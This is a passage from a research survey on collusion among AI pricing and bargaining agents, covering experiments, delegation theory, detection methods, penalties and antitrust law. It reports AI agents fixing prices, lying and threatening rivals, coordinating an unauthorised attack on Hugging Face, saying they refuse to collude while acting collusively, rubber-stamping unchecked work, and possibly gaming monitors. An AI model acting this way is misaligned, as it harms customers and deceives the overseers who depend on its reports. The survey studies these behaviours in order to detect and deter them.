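A seller with a small share has little to lose from a cartel's collapse. Under the 1 − *s* rule, a seller with 5 percent of the market needs a δ of at least 0.95 to keep to the agreement, while one with 35 percent needs only 0.65.

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, found a similar divide in a market where firms chose how much to produce and total output set the price. GPT-4 ran five firms with market shares of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 percent. The four largest produced less than they would in the competitive equilibrium, while the smallest produced more. Prices ended 12 to 32 percent above the competitive level, and the smallest firm earned more than twice its competitive profit.

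The larger firms had little reason to stop a small firm from expanding. If a firm with 5 percent of the market doubles its output, total supply grows by only 5 percent, and flooding the market to punish it would cost the larger firms far more than the expansion does. Their restraint seems to have kept prices up. When the researchers replaced the two largest firms' agents with programs that chose the most profitable reply to the previous round, prices fell almost to the competitive level.

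The researchers did only three runs of each kind and never forced a firm to overproduce to see whether the others would retaliate. But GPT-4 found the competitive equilibrium in all three runs against a rival that always played its equilibrium strategy, so simple incompetence is a less likely reason for the low output.

### Sellers that run different models

Rival firms may also buy their agents from different suppliers. Lee put four sellers into the simulated pricing market, using the cheapest current models from Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table leaves out three of the combinations that included GPT.

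| Models in the market | Profit gain | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

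The GPT sellers' profit gain was negative because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, not because they competed hard.

Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Across all runs, the average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Profits were high when Gemini was mixed with Claude or with DeepSeek, and low in the market with one of each model. But on Lee's main test, none of the seven comparisons of particular mixtures was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The drop in the market with one of each model did narrowly pass a second test.

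Gemini's opening price is one possible explanation. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, higher than Claude's 2.50 and the average opening price of the other two. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped changing, so markets that started higher tended to end higher.

The sellers that kept prices up earned less than those that undercut them. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent gap gave DeepSeek a profit gain of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. After round 30, Gemini answered a new undercut with its own price cut only 22 percent of the time.

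Such weak retaliation suggests that no cartel was enforcing these prices, even though they looked collusive. The prices might not last once principals compared results. A firm running Gemini could earn more by switching to DeepSeek, but if every firm switched, the market would have four DeepSeek sellers and a profit gain of about 0.24.

### When capacity is scarce

Agents that set prices can all gain by doing the same thing. When agents share a resource that can't serve them all at once, some have to wait while others use it.

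In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. If demand stayed within capacity, agents that used the resource gained a point and those that stayed away lost one. If demand exceeded capacity, the scoring reversed. Very small language models, including GPT-2 from 2019, predicted demand, and ordinary code turned their predictions into choices.

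When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, a mix of different models overloaded it more often than seven agents flipping coins independently. When it could serve more than half, a mix of models that learned from experience almost never overloaded it. Johnson attributes the reversal to blocs. In the version where agents could sense each other's groupings, they typically split into two opposing groups of three and one loner. Three agents acting together overload a resource that can serve two, but not a resource that can serve four. The grouping rule was part of the simulation's code, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would form blocs by themselves.

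The finding that diversity makes scarcity worse also depends on the comparison with coins. The coins were weighted to match the capacity, which the agents didn't know. With room for two, each coin gave a two-in-seven chance of trying, which would overload about 32 percent of rounds. When capacity was scarce, identical models that learned did worse than all the others, including the diverse ones. So replacing one shared model with several could reduce overload, though weighted coins would reduce it further.

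Johnson also reports that some agents did very well while the system failed. When the resource had room for only one agent, overloads occurred in 91.5 percent of rounds, yet agents that followed their model's forecast won 84.2 percent of the time in the version with groups. Staying away during an overload counts as a win, so most of those wins probably came from staying away rather than from getting the resource.

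Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. Mori and Johnson (2026) found in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* that language-model agents in a similar game often did worse than coin flips, and that more capable agents overloaded the system more. Agents can also underuse a resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents choose between two servers. With each of the five models tested, groups left some of the recovered capacity unused even after receiving shared evidence of the recovery.

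Diversity among models can therefore weaken a cartel, as it seems to have done in Lee's market with one of each model, but it can also make a scramble for resources worse than independent choices would. Similarity can also hinder a cartel that divides up customers, because its members need to make different choices.

### Many rivals, one model

Firms that use the same model share its tendencies. In Lee's experiment, all the Claude sellers opened at one price and all the Gemini sellers at another, so competitors using the same model would start at a common price without communicating. Shared tendencies can also hurt the firms. In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, prices froze at 3.00, and each firm earned less than half its competitive profit.

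*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of freight markets, cites experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when different choices earned higher payoffs. People in the same position learned to make different choices.

However, a shared model is neither necessary nor sufficient for high prices. Half of the all-DeepSeek markets settled near the competitive price, and the mixture of Gemini and Claude earned more than either model did alone. Lee also cites Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

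If every seller in a market rented its agent from the same company, an update could also raise or lower all their prices together, without any of their principals deciding to change them. In the runs by Fish and colleagues, GPT-5.2 set much lower prices than GPT-4 under the same prompt.

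## How principals' instructions change the outcome

An agent told to "earn more than your rival" has less to gain from a cartel or a truce than one told to "earn as much as you can."

### Wanting more, or wanting more than the rival

Suppose each agent values its own profit minus α times its rival's. An agent with an α of 0 cares only about its own profit, and one with an α of 1 cares only about its lead over its rival.

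In the two-seller market, each seller earns 500 a round when both charge 20. An agent values this at 500 − 500α. Undercutting slightly is still worth almost 1,000, because the rival then earns nothing, and afterwards both charge 10 and earn nothing. The cartel holds if

500(1 − α)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,000, or δ ≥ (1 + α)/2.

A relative goal also makes a contest more wasteful, because whatever part of the prize one agent wins, its rival loses. In the earlier contest for a prize of 1,000, each agent now spends 250(1 + α), and a truce needs a δ of at least 2/(3 − α).

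| α | δ needed for the cartel | δ needed for the truce | Each agent spends without a truce | Each agent nets without a truce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 375 | 125 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 0 |

Since δ is always below 1, neither arrangement can last when α is 1. Customers in the market then benefit, paying 10 instead of 20, but in the contest the agents use up the whole prize.

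Matsumura and Matsushima, in *Competitiveness and Stability of Collusive Behavior*, also find that relative goals destabilize collusion. *Collusive Stability with Relative Performance and Network Externalities* (2024) identifies two opposing effects of such goals. They make competition fiercer after collusion breaks down, which strengthens the punishment for cheating, but they also make cheating more attractive because it hurts the rival. The paper claims that relative goals stabilize a cartel when network effects are strong, meaning that a product is worth much more to each buyer when many others use it. This exception is doubtful because the paper's formula for competitive output turns negative at exactly the strength of network effects where the exception begins.

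Evidence from executive pay is harder to interpret. According to the same paper, Bloomfield and colleagues found that firms were more likely to tie chief executives' pay to relative performance while they belonged to an illegal cartel. The researchers were studying whether firms avoid such pay because they fear sabotage, and firms may have less to fear from rivals they are colluding with. The finding therefore doesn't show that such pay helps cartels.

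Telling agents that only the top earner survives pushes α toward 1, which makes cartels harder to sustain. But two sellers could still match each other's prices if a tie lets both survive, and with three or more agents, two could work together against a third. A relative goal is also a form of the spite that Clifton describes. An agent with an α of 0.5 gains by spending any amount less than 50 to make its rival lose 100.

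Language models may not follow the formula closely, because in Fish and colleagues' experiments the prompt's wording mattered more than a stated preference for early profit.

### Choosing an agent with different aims

A principal that cares only about its own profit can sometimes earn more by choosing an agent that cares about something else. Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers showed in 1985 how it works when firms choose how much to produce.

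Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the price exceeds the unit cost by 1 minus their total output. If both agents maximize profit, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Now suppose firm A's owner tells its agent to count every unit it produces as worth an extra 1/4, and B's agent knows this. A's agent raises its output to 1/2. B's agent expects this increase and cuts its own output to 1/4. A's profit rises to 1/8 and B's falls to 1/16.

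B's owner can reward output too. If both owners do, each sets the extra reward at 1/5 and earns 2/25, as *Delegation and Firms' Ability to Collude* (Lambertini and Trombetta, 1998) shows using Vickers's model.

| Which agents get a reward for output? | A's profit | B's profit | Price above cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.33 |
| Only A's | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.20 |

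Each owner does better by rewarding output, whatever the other owner does. This puts them in a prisoner's dilemma, and customers benefit from the lower price. Owners who compete repeatedly can avoid the dilemma if both let their agents maximize profit, which requires a discount factor δ of at least 25/81 (about 0.31).

Owners can also collude through the instructions they give their agents. If each owner makes its agent count every unit produced as a loss of 1/4, each agent produces 1/4, and together they produce as much as a monopolist would. Each agent is doing the best it can under its own instructions, without colluding with the other. Lambertini and Trombetta calculate that this cartel among owners needs a discount factor (δ) of about 0.61, compared with 0.53 for firms that collude directly on output.

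The incentive reverses when firms set prices for somewhat different products. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) shows that each owner then wants an agent that keeps its price high, because the rival will respond by charging more. Prices rise above the competitive level and both firms earn more.

An owner can make an agent compete less aggressively by telling it to value the rival's profit, which amounts to a negative α. An example based on the model in Delbono and Lambertini (2020), *On the collusive nature of managerial contracts based on comparative performance*, shows the effect on price. Suppose production is free, nobody will pay more than 100, and the two products are close substitutes, at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agents set prices to maximize their own firms' profits, they charge about 17, while a monopolist would charge 50. But each owner does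 best to choose an α of about −0.67, which raises the price to 30 even if the firms meet only once. If the firms chose quantities instead, each owner would choose an α of about 0.29, and the price would fall from 36, also to 30.

Delbono and Lambertini cite data from 1999 in which executives' pay rose with their rivals' profits, even in industries where the theory predicts the opposite. They think antitrust authorities should look at contracts that tie pay to rivals' profits. But the same pattern could appear if executives earn more when their whole industry does well.

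### Instructions that rivals can see

Strategic delegation works only if the rival knows about the instructions. If B's agent can't tell that A's agent is rewarded for output, it has no reason to cut its own output. Lambertini and Trombetta cite a 1991 result by Michael Katz that delegation has no effect when contracts are hidden.

Fershtman and Judd expect managers to learn each other's incentives through repeated dealings, since firms rarely change their managers' contracts. A firm can rewrite an AI agent's prompt in minutes, so rivals may learn less about the agent's current instructions from its past behavior. Fershtman and Judd also show that when firms choose quantities, owners have less reason to distort their agents' goals as the number of firms grows.

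Instructions can support much larger joint gains when everyone knows them. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) prove that any outcome that can't be improved for one principal without hurting another can become the only equilibrium. That outcome could be a truce that saves both principals money or a cartel that overcharges their customers, who have no part in the contracts.

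### Agents that bargain too hard

Visible instructions can also start fights. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) study leaders who have more to gain from war, relative to what they risk, than their countries do. If neither leader is biased in this way, a payment from one country to the other can prevent war, provided the peace can be enforced, but if the bias is large enough, no payment can. Yet when payments are possible, at least one country will choose a biased leader, because that leader can bargain for more.

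The earlier example shows why a principal might be tempted to send an agent that ignores the cost of fighting. A had a 60 percent chance of winning a prize worth 1,000, and fighting would cost each side 100, so a deal could give A anything from 500 to 700. Suppose the agents would settle in the middle, at 600. If A's agent ignores the cost of fighting, it will refuse anything below 600. The middle of the remaining range, 600 to 700, is 650, so A's principal gains 50.

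If B's principal does the same, B's agent will insist on at least 400. The only deal left gives A 600, as before, so neither principal has gained, and any overconfidence on either side now causes a fight. If either agent also valued winning for its own sake, no deal would satisfy both.

A principal could create such an agent by accident, for instance by scoring it on contracts won without subtracting legal bills. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends Jackson and Morelli's model to long-serving leaders. It finds that a country that can choose its leader will always choose one biased toward war, and that war sometimes breaks out only after a long delay.

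### Obedient agents and bad outcomes

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), by Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, treats competition between rival principals' agents as part of a more general problem. It separates failures of control, where an agent doesn't do what its principal wants, from failures of cooperation, where agents don't work well together. Either can happen because the parties want different things or because the agents aren't capable enough.

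Hammond and colleagues noted that faithful agents can still end up in conflict. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when two agents share their principals' aims exactly and pursue them without error, the game's only equilibrium can be almost the worst outcome for the principals. They also simulated small random games, in which principals did better when control and cooperation improved. Alignment mattered more than capability in these simulations, which the researchers attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games.

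The model includes only the principals' welfare, so a successful cartel would count as good cooperation. It also doesn't focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agents. Those responses matter because an owner may deliberately choose an agent whose aims differ from its own, as the examples of strategic delegation show.

### Personas in a race

Fershtman and Judd point out that an owner who wants an aggressive agent can hire one known to be aggressive instead of paying another to act that way. A principal using a language model can do the same by choosing an aggressive model or giving a model an aggressive persona.

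In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), language models ran companies in an imaginary race to develop AI. In each round, a company could advance 1 step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. The company furthest ahead at the end won a prize of 100, but the more often it had chosen the unsafe option, the more likely it was to lose everything.

In races with three to five companies, the prompt's description of an executive's attitude to risk made a large difference to GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. When leading or tied for the lead, it chose the unsafe option 5.9 percent of the time with the most cautious personas, 19.7 percent with no persona, and 63.2 percent with the boldest personas. GPT-5.4-nano, another small model, chose it 83.6 percent of the time with no persona, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the persona.

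Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory. When they quizzed a different small model on the game, it recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent. A persona may therefore change a model's choices even when the model can't reliably predict their consequences.

### What training might teach

Developers influence an agent's aims before any principal writes a prompt. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) of the Cooperative AI Foundation warns that different ways of training agents together could each cause a different problem.

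Cooperative training could make agents too willing to follow a group. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent was an important reason they deferred to others.

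The agents did coordinate, but OpenAI's explanation is a judgment, not the result of a controlled comparison. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring systems and used models less likely to refuse cyber tasks. All the agents worked for the same company, so the incident doesn't show that agents of rival principals would defer to each other. Anderson's further concern, that strong deference makes large-scale collusion more likely, is plausible but untested.

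Relative-performance training rewards agents for how much they appear to contribute to a shared task. Anderson expects this could lead them to claim credit for others' work, do less themselves, or hide their methods so that teammates can't copy them. This is conjecture, since Anderson cites no experiment that tests it. But it fits the α formula, because an agent rewarded for outdoing its teammates gains when they do worse.

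Training agents to outearn each other might teach them to exploit or fight their rivals. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed Claude's lies, threats and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena to training for business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. Anderson writes that the behaviors disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training.

Opus 4.8 still fixed prices in the Arena, though less often, so "disappeared" is too strong. The drop suggests that training affects how readily agents collude. It doesn't show that competitive training leads mainly to conflict, because the training Anthropic removed wasn't purely competitive and produced cartels as well as threats. Anthropic also removed the business training and the training to resist hostile agents from the same model, so it's unclear which one led Claude to form cartels.

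## How collusion among agents is detected and disrupted

Developers can train agents to collude less, and principals can rewrite their prompts, but a competition authority usually controls neither the training nor the prompts. It has to detect the collusion first, and the methods it can use depend on what it can see. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) points out that this access is partly a policy choice, because regulation determines how much data and code firms must hand over, and firms want to keep both confidential.

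### With prices only

A screen is a statistical check for patterns that are more common under collusion than under competition. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) distinguishes structural screens, which identify markets where collusion would be easy, from behavioral screens, which use the firms' own prices or bids.

One common behavioral screen is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average. Suppose four firms bid 90, 100, 110 and 120 for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The average is 105 and the standard deviation is about 13, so the coefficient is 12 percent. If the firms had instead agreed that one would win at 115 while the others bid 118, 120 and 123, the coefficient would be about 3 percent. Several studies reviewed in *On suspicious tracks* (2023) found that the coefficient falls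 while a cartel is active. The spread of Danish concrete prices also narrowed after the authorities began publishing them.

A shared cost increase can produce the same pattern without collusion. Suppose the four competing firms all need a part that now costs 105 more, and each adds 105 to its bid. The gaps between the bids stay the same, but the average doubles to 210, so the coefficient halves to 6 percent. According to *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021), a halving of the median coefficient could indicate collusion, but here the cost increase alone would cause it.

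An investigator who knows about an outside shock to the market can allow for it when testing for collusion. *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (Hespanhol, 2020) proposes a test of whether some competitive equilibrium could explain the firms' prices, given the shocks. So far, Hespanhol has demonstrated the test only in simulated markets.

Cartels that include only some of the bidders are harder to spot, because the other bids hide the narrow spread of the members' bids. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2025) describes addressing this by calculating each screen for every possible group of three or four bids. With ten bidders there are 330 such groups, so some will probably look suspicious by chance.

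AI agents add another source of false alarms, since sellers using the same model may settle on the same price without coordinating. Before-and-after comparisons also fail if the agents have colluded since the market opened. Screens are therefore best used to decide whom to investigate. *On suspicious tracks* treats screening as the first step of a longer process, and wrongly flagged firms can face heavy legal costs.

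### With one seller's data

A more direct test is to check, from a seller's own records, whether it could have earned more by charging a different price, given what its rivals charged. A competitive seller takes such gains when it finds them, while a cartel member passes them up to keep to the agreement.

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose a test based on a seller's calibrated regret, also called swap regret. This is the most the seller could have gained per round, on average, by consistently replacing each price it used with another. If regret shrinks toward zero as the seller learns, they count its conduct as non-collusive. The test needs no evidence about what the rivals intended or whether they communicated.

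In the two-seller market, suppose both sellers always charge 20 and prices must be whole numbers. If a seller's unit cost is *c*, it earns 50 × (20 − *c*) a round. By charging 19 it would have won all 100 customers and earned 100 × (19 − *c*). Its regret is the difference:

100 × (19 − *c*) − 50 × (20 − *c*) = 900 − 50*c*.

| Unit cost | Regret per round |
|---|---|
| 10 | 400 |
| 12 | 300 |
| 15 | 150 |
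| 18 | 0 |

The authority may not know the true cost of 10, so the test uses whichever plausible cost gives the lowest regret. If the authority can narrow the cost down to between 9 and 12, the seller's regret is at least 300 and the seller fails. If any cost up to 18 seems plausible, the seller passes.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) also shows this weakness in simulations of Q-learning programs that had settled on high prices. The programs showed high regret when the range of costs was narrow and accurate, but their regret looked low when the range extended far above the true cost. The authority would therefore still have to investigate what it reasonably costs to supply the product.

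The test also requires an estimate of how much the seller would have sold at a price of 19. In the 2024 version, the seller's program picks its price at random each round, giving every possible price at least a small chance, and records each price's probability. If it charges 19 in 5 percent of rounds, each of those rounds counts twenty times in the estimate. The 2024 paper shows how to add this randomization to any good pricing program at a small cost in profit.

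The 2025 version no longer requires a seller to try every price. For prices the seller never charged, the authority assumes the highest regret that fits the data. A seller that avoids 13 out of superstition can still pass, because it can't sell more at 13 than at 12. But the seller in the example can't pass by never trying 19, because the authority would assume that 19 might have won every customer.

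A weaker test would check only whether some single fixed price would have earned more. The 2024 paper gives an example with two sellers in which this test fails. One always charges 0.66. The other can recognize shoppers who value both products at 0.50 or less, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No fixed price would have earned the second seller more, so it passes the weaker test. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this.

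Requiring every seller to pass would also rule out the high prices that arose without threats in the earlier example with sellers A and B. A passes because its program has no swap regret. B, which draws its price at random, fails because it could have earned over 600 more per round by just undercutting A.

However, a seller can fail the test through incompetence rather than collusion. Tran and Yu's small models charged high prices but never punished a price cut. They would have failed because they could have earned more by charging less. Hartline and colleagues accept that a seller that fails may not be colluding, but argue that good programs can pass easily enough for the law to require it. On that view, the test is more useful as a standard for pricing software than as proof of a cartel.

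### With access to the agents

An authority that can inspect the agents could read their code or run them on invented market data, as Harrington has suggested. Hartline and his coauthors doubt that either is enough, because a neural network's code reveals little about its behavior and testers can cover only a small fraction of the situations an agent might meet. They also cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning that a product may behave well only while it is being tested. Forcing one agent to cut its price, as Tran and Yu did, would at least show how a rival responds to cheating, provided the authority can reproduce the market.

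When agents communicate, investigators can compare their messages with their actions. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing system for this, though its agents share a task and don't work for rivals. The agents assign software jobs, transfer hospital patients or schedule meetings, and each gets a score that counts toward the group's total. The researchers then give two agents a private channel.

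The researchers assess the agents' actions by calculating how much more each agent could have scored if it alone had chosen differently. If the two agents with a private channel could each have scored 1 point more and the others 3 points more, the pair has an advantage of 2. A language model also reads the messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5. The researchers compare both measures with those from runs that had only a public channel.

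| | Agents told only to do the shared task | Pair told to maximize its own joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Models in which the pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models in which the message rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The left-hand column is weak evidence of spontaneous collusion. If the private channel made no difference, the advantage would still rise by chance in 11 or more of 19 models about a third of the time. The channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, so a real advantage might come from better coordination rather than secrecy.

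Across models, what agents said about colluding was only weakly related to what they did. In some runs, agents planned to collude but then chose ordinary actions. Fable 5 did the reverse, refusing in writing to join a vending cartel but then acting collusively. An investigator who reads only the messages could therefore accuse agents that never carried out a plan and miss others that did.

The agent that controls shared resources also deserves closer attention than others, because coalitions in the hospital simulations achieved their aims more reliably when they included it. Nakamura and colleagues report that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records each significantly reduced collusion.

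Some audits for collusion assume that the auditor already knows which agents belong to the coalition, which a real authority would have to work out. Detection is harder still when agents bargain in private over a lawsuit or a one-off contract, because there are no public prices to screen and perhaps no repeated choices from which to estimate regret. The authority would need the offers, the final terms and some idea of what each side would have done without a deal. Agents may also conceal their coordination, so an innocent-looking record doesn't prove that they acted independently.

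### Written bans and enforced penalties

Regulators have long experience disrupting collusion in human cartels. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts anti-collusion methods into five families: sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance. It also proposes ways to apply each to AI agents.

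Agents differ from firms in ways that could weaken these tools. Idowu and colleagues note that when coordination emerges from several agents, it can be hard to say which one is responsible. People can easily copy or modify an agent, so a suspended agent might return under another name. Agents may also learn to evade the authority's detection methods.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested sanctions and monitoring in a market where two firms each choose how much of two products to make. As in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, the concern is that the firms will divide the market, each taking one product. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. Each pair had 15 runs under each of three regimes, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

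Under the first regime, the agents maximized profit. Under the second, their prompts also contained a written ban on collusion and market division. Under the third, a program monitored public market data for signs of collusion, such as firms changing output together or each concentrating on one product. It could warn a firm, then fine it 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally suspend it from the market. Firms that resumed competing could earn credits that reduced their fines.

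The researchers scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), according to how much the firms specialized and how concentrated each product's supply became, compared with the competitive equilibrium.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

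The written ban made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini's score was higher with it (3.60) than without it (2.93). Enforced penalties lowered the score in all six pairings.

The explanation in *Institutional AI* is that a penalty works if its expected cost is at least as large as the gain from colluding:

chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty ≥ extra profit from collusion.

In the two-seller market, colluding earns each seller an extra 500 a round. If each round of collusion has a one in four chance of being penalized, the penalty must be at least 2,000 to deter them. A fine of 500 would deter these sellers only if detection were certain. A written ban with no chance of a penalty adds nothing to the expected penalty, so it works only on agents that follow rules even when breaking them carries no penalty.

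The size of the improvement is uncertain, however, because the program penalized high concentration and specialization, which the collusion score also measures. The agents received notices about what the program was monitoring, so they may have learned to avoid its warning signs without competing much harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds. The fall in profit isn't conclusive either, since fines may account for some of it. The agents also kept triggering penalties, and the program issued 427 fines over the 90 runs.

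### Warnings, damages and a new seller

Garra tested three interventions in the simulated pricing market, where DeepSeek-V3.1 agents had charged more under Fish and colleagues' prompt P1 than under P2. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market.

The second reduced each firm's profit by its expected damages. This penalty grew as the firm kept charging more than the competitive price, and it also depended on the chance of detection, which rose with the average market price. Agents saw their reduced profits but not the formula. The idea comes from a 2005 model by Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually settles on, while a fixed fine doesn't change it.

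The third intervention added a seller that set its price at random around the old competitive price of 1.47. With this extra seller, the competitive price for the other two was about 1.38. Each combination of prompt and intervention had seven runs.

| Intervention | Average price, P1 | Average price, P2 | P1 runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 6 of 7 |
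| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 3 of 7 |
| Random new seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 0 of 7 |

Unlike the written ban in the two-product market, the warning seems to have helped. The average overcharge under P1 fell by more than half. The two experiments used different models and games, and a warning about monitoring may suggest consequences that a bare ban does not. With seven runs each, chance could also explain part of the difference. Garra reports that the gap between P1 and P2 was no longer statistically significant after the warning, but that result doesn't test whether the warning lowered prices.

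Expected damages brought P1 prices close to the competitive level. In the final 50 rounds, the penalty averaged less than 5 percent of P1 agents' profit, and Garra found no clear sign in the agents' plans that they had recognized a regulator. But the penalty relied on the exact competitive price, which a real authority would have to estimate.

The new seller lowered prices most. It ignored what the others charged, so unlike a profit-seeking newcomer, it couldn't join a cartel. Garra cautions that the new seller may have lowered prices through ordinary competition rather than by breaking up coordination, and that a regulator shouldn't necessarily want prices below the competitive level.

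### Agents that keep colluding

Penalties may work less well on agents that have already learned to collude. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that check computer code and then accept or reject each other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only after seeing its partner's complete record, but the record is always too long to send. A reward for correct verdicts usually makes accepting worthwhile anyway. Cahyono counts a round as collusive when both agents accept.

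These agents share a task and don't represent rival principals, so the experiment shows how a shared habit of breaking rules can persist, not how price cartels behave. For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs after collusion had formed, then restarted the pairs from those histories under different conditions. The table shows the share of later rounds in which the pairs colluded.

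| Change after collusion formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for breaking the rule | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Agents that had never received the reward didn't collude, so the reward started the behavior, but removing it didn't reliably end the collusion because the agents' memory sustained it. Cahyono also tried deleting only part of the agents' memory, either past messages, private reflections or the reasons for earlier verdicts. Collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and missing part, and ended only when GPT-6-Luna lost its past messages.

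Letting the agents send complete records, which removed the original cause, also worked. Colluding pairs stopped approving work they hadn't checked. They accepted deliberately faulty work in 2 of 135 cases across the three models, and agents with no memory accepted none.

Price cartels are harder to fix at the source, because agents form them for the extra profit. A pricing agent's memory could be erased, but it would also lose what it had learned about its customers, and agents starting fresh could form a new cartel if the incentive remained. An authority that ends a cartel should therefore keep watching prices after imposing a fine.

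### What the law prohibits

Detecting high prices or even tacit collusion may not be enough to win a case. Hartline and colleagues explain that, under the prevailing reading of US antitrust law, liability requires an agreement. The Supreme Court said in 1993 that tacit collusion is "not in itself unlawful." Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but parallel price increases are not enough without evidence that tends to rule out independent decisions. This is partly for a practical reason, since a judge can't easily order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react when it sets prices.

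*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) notes that tacit collusion by autonomous algorithms may not violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. In Anthropic's pricing game, the agents' private messages about price floors would at least be evidence of an agreement. Their later matching of public prices would be much harder to prosecute, even if customers paid the same.

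Antitrust enforcers can more easily challenge software that pools rivals' data. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that its rent-setting software let landlords share confidential information and align their rents. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would stop the software from using competitors' current private data to set rents. The case depends on the shared supplier, so it doesn't establish that separate agents break the law when they learn to charge high prices on their own.

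San Francisco banned automated rent-setting. Hartline and colleagues criticize the ban for also excluding programs that would increase competition. California's Assembly Bill 325, in effect since January 2026, prohibits using a pricing algorithm shared by two or more firms as part of an anticompetitive agreement. It also prohibits coercing another firm into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. A 2025 New York law restricts landlords' use of software that combines several owners' rental data to recommend rents. All three laws target particular kinds of software or shared algorithms, so an agent that only watches public prices could fall outside them.

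European law covers more than explicit agreements. Article 101 of the EU treaty and the UK's Competition Act 1998 also prohibit "concerted practices," in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation. Firms can still adapt independently to what their rivals do. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm can't avoid liability by arguing that an algorithm set its prices. However, not every high price set by an algorithm is illegal.

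Lawmakers could fill the gap by requiring pricing programs to pass a regret test, which doesn't depend on finding an agreement. Another approach is to restrict what the programs can observe. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* found that collusive outcomes depend strongly on which information the programs use to set prices, which supports this approach.

### Stopping cartels without preventing truces

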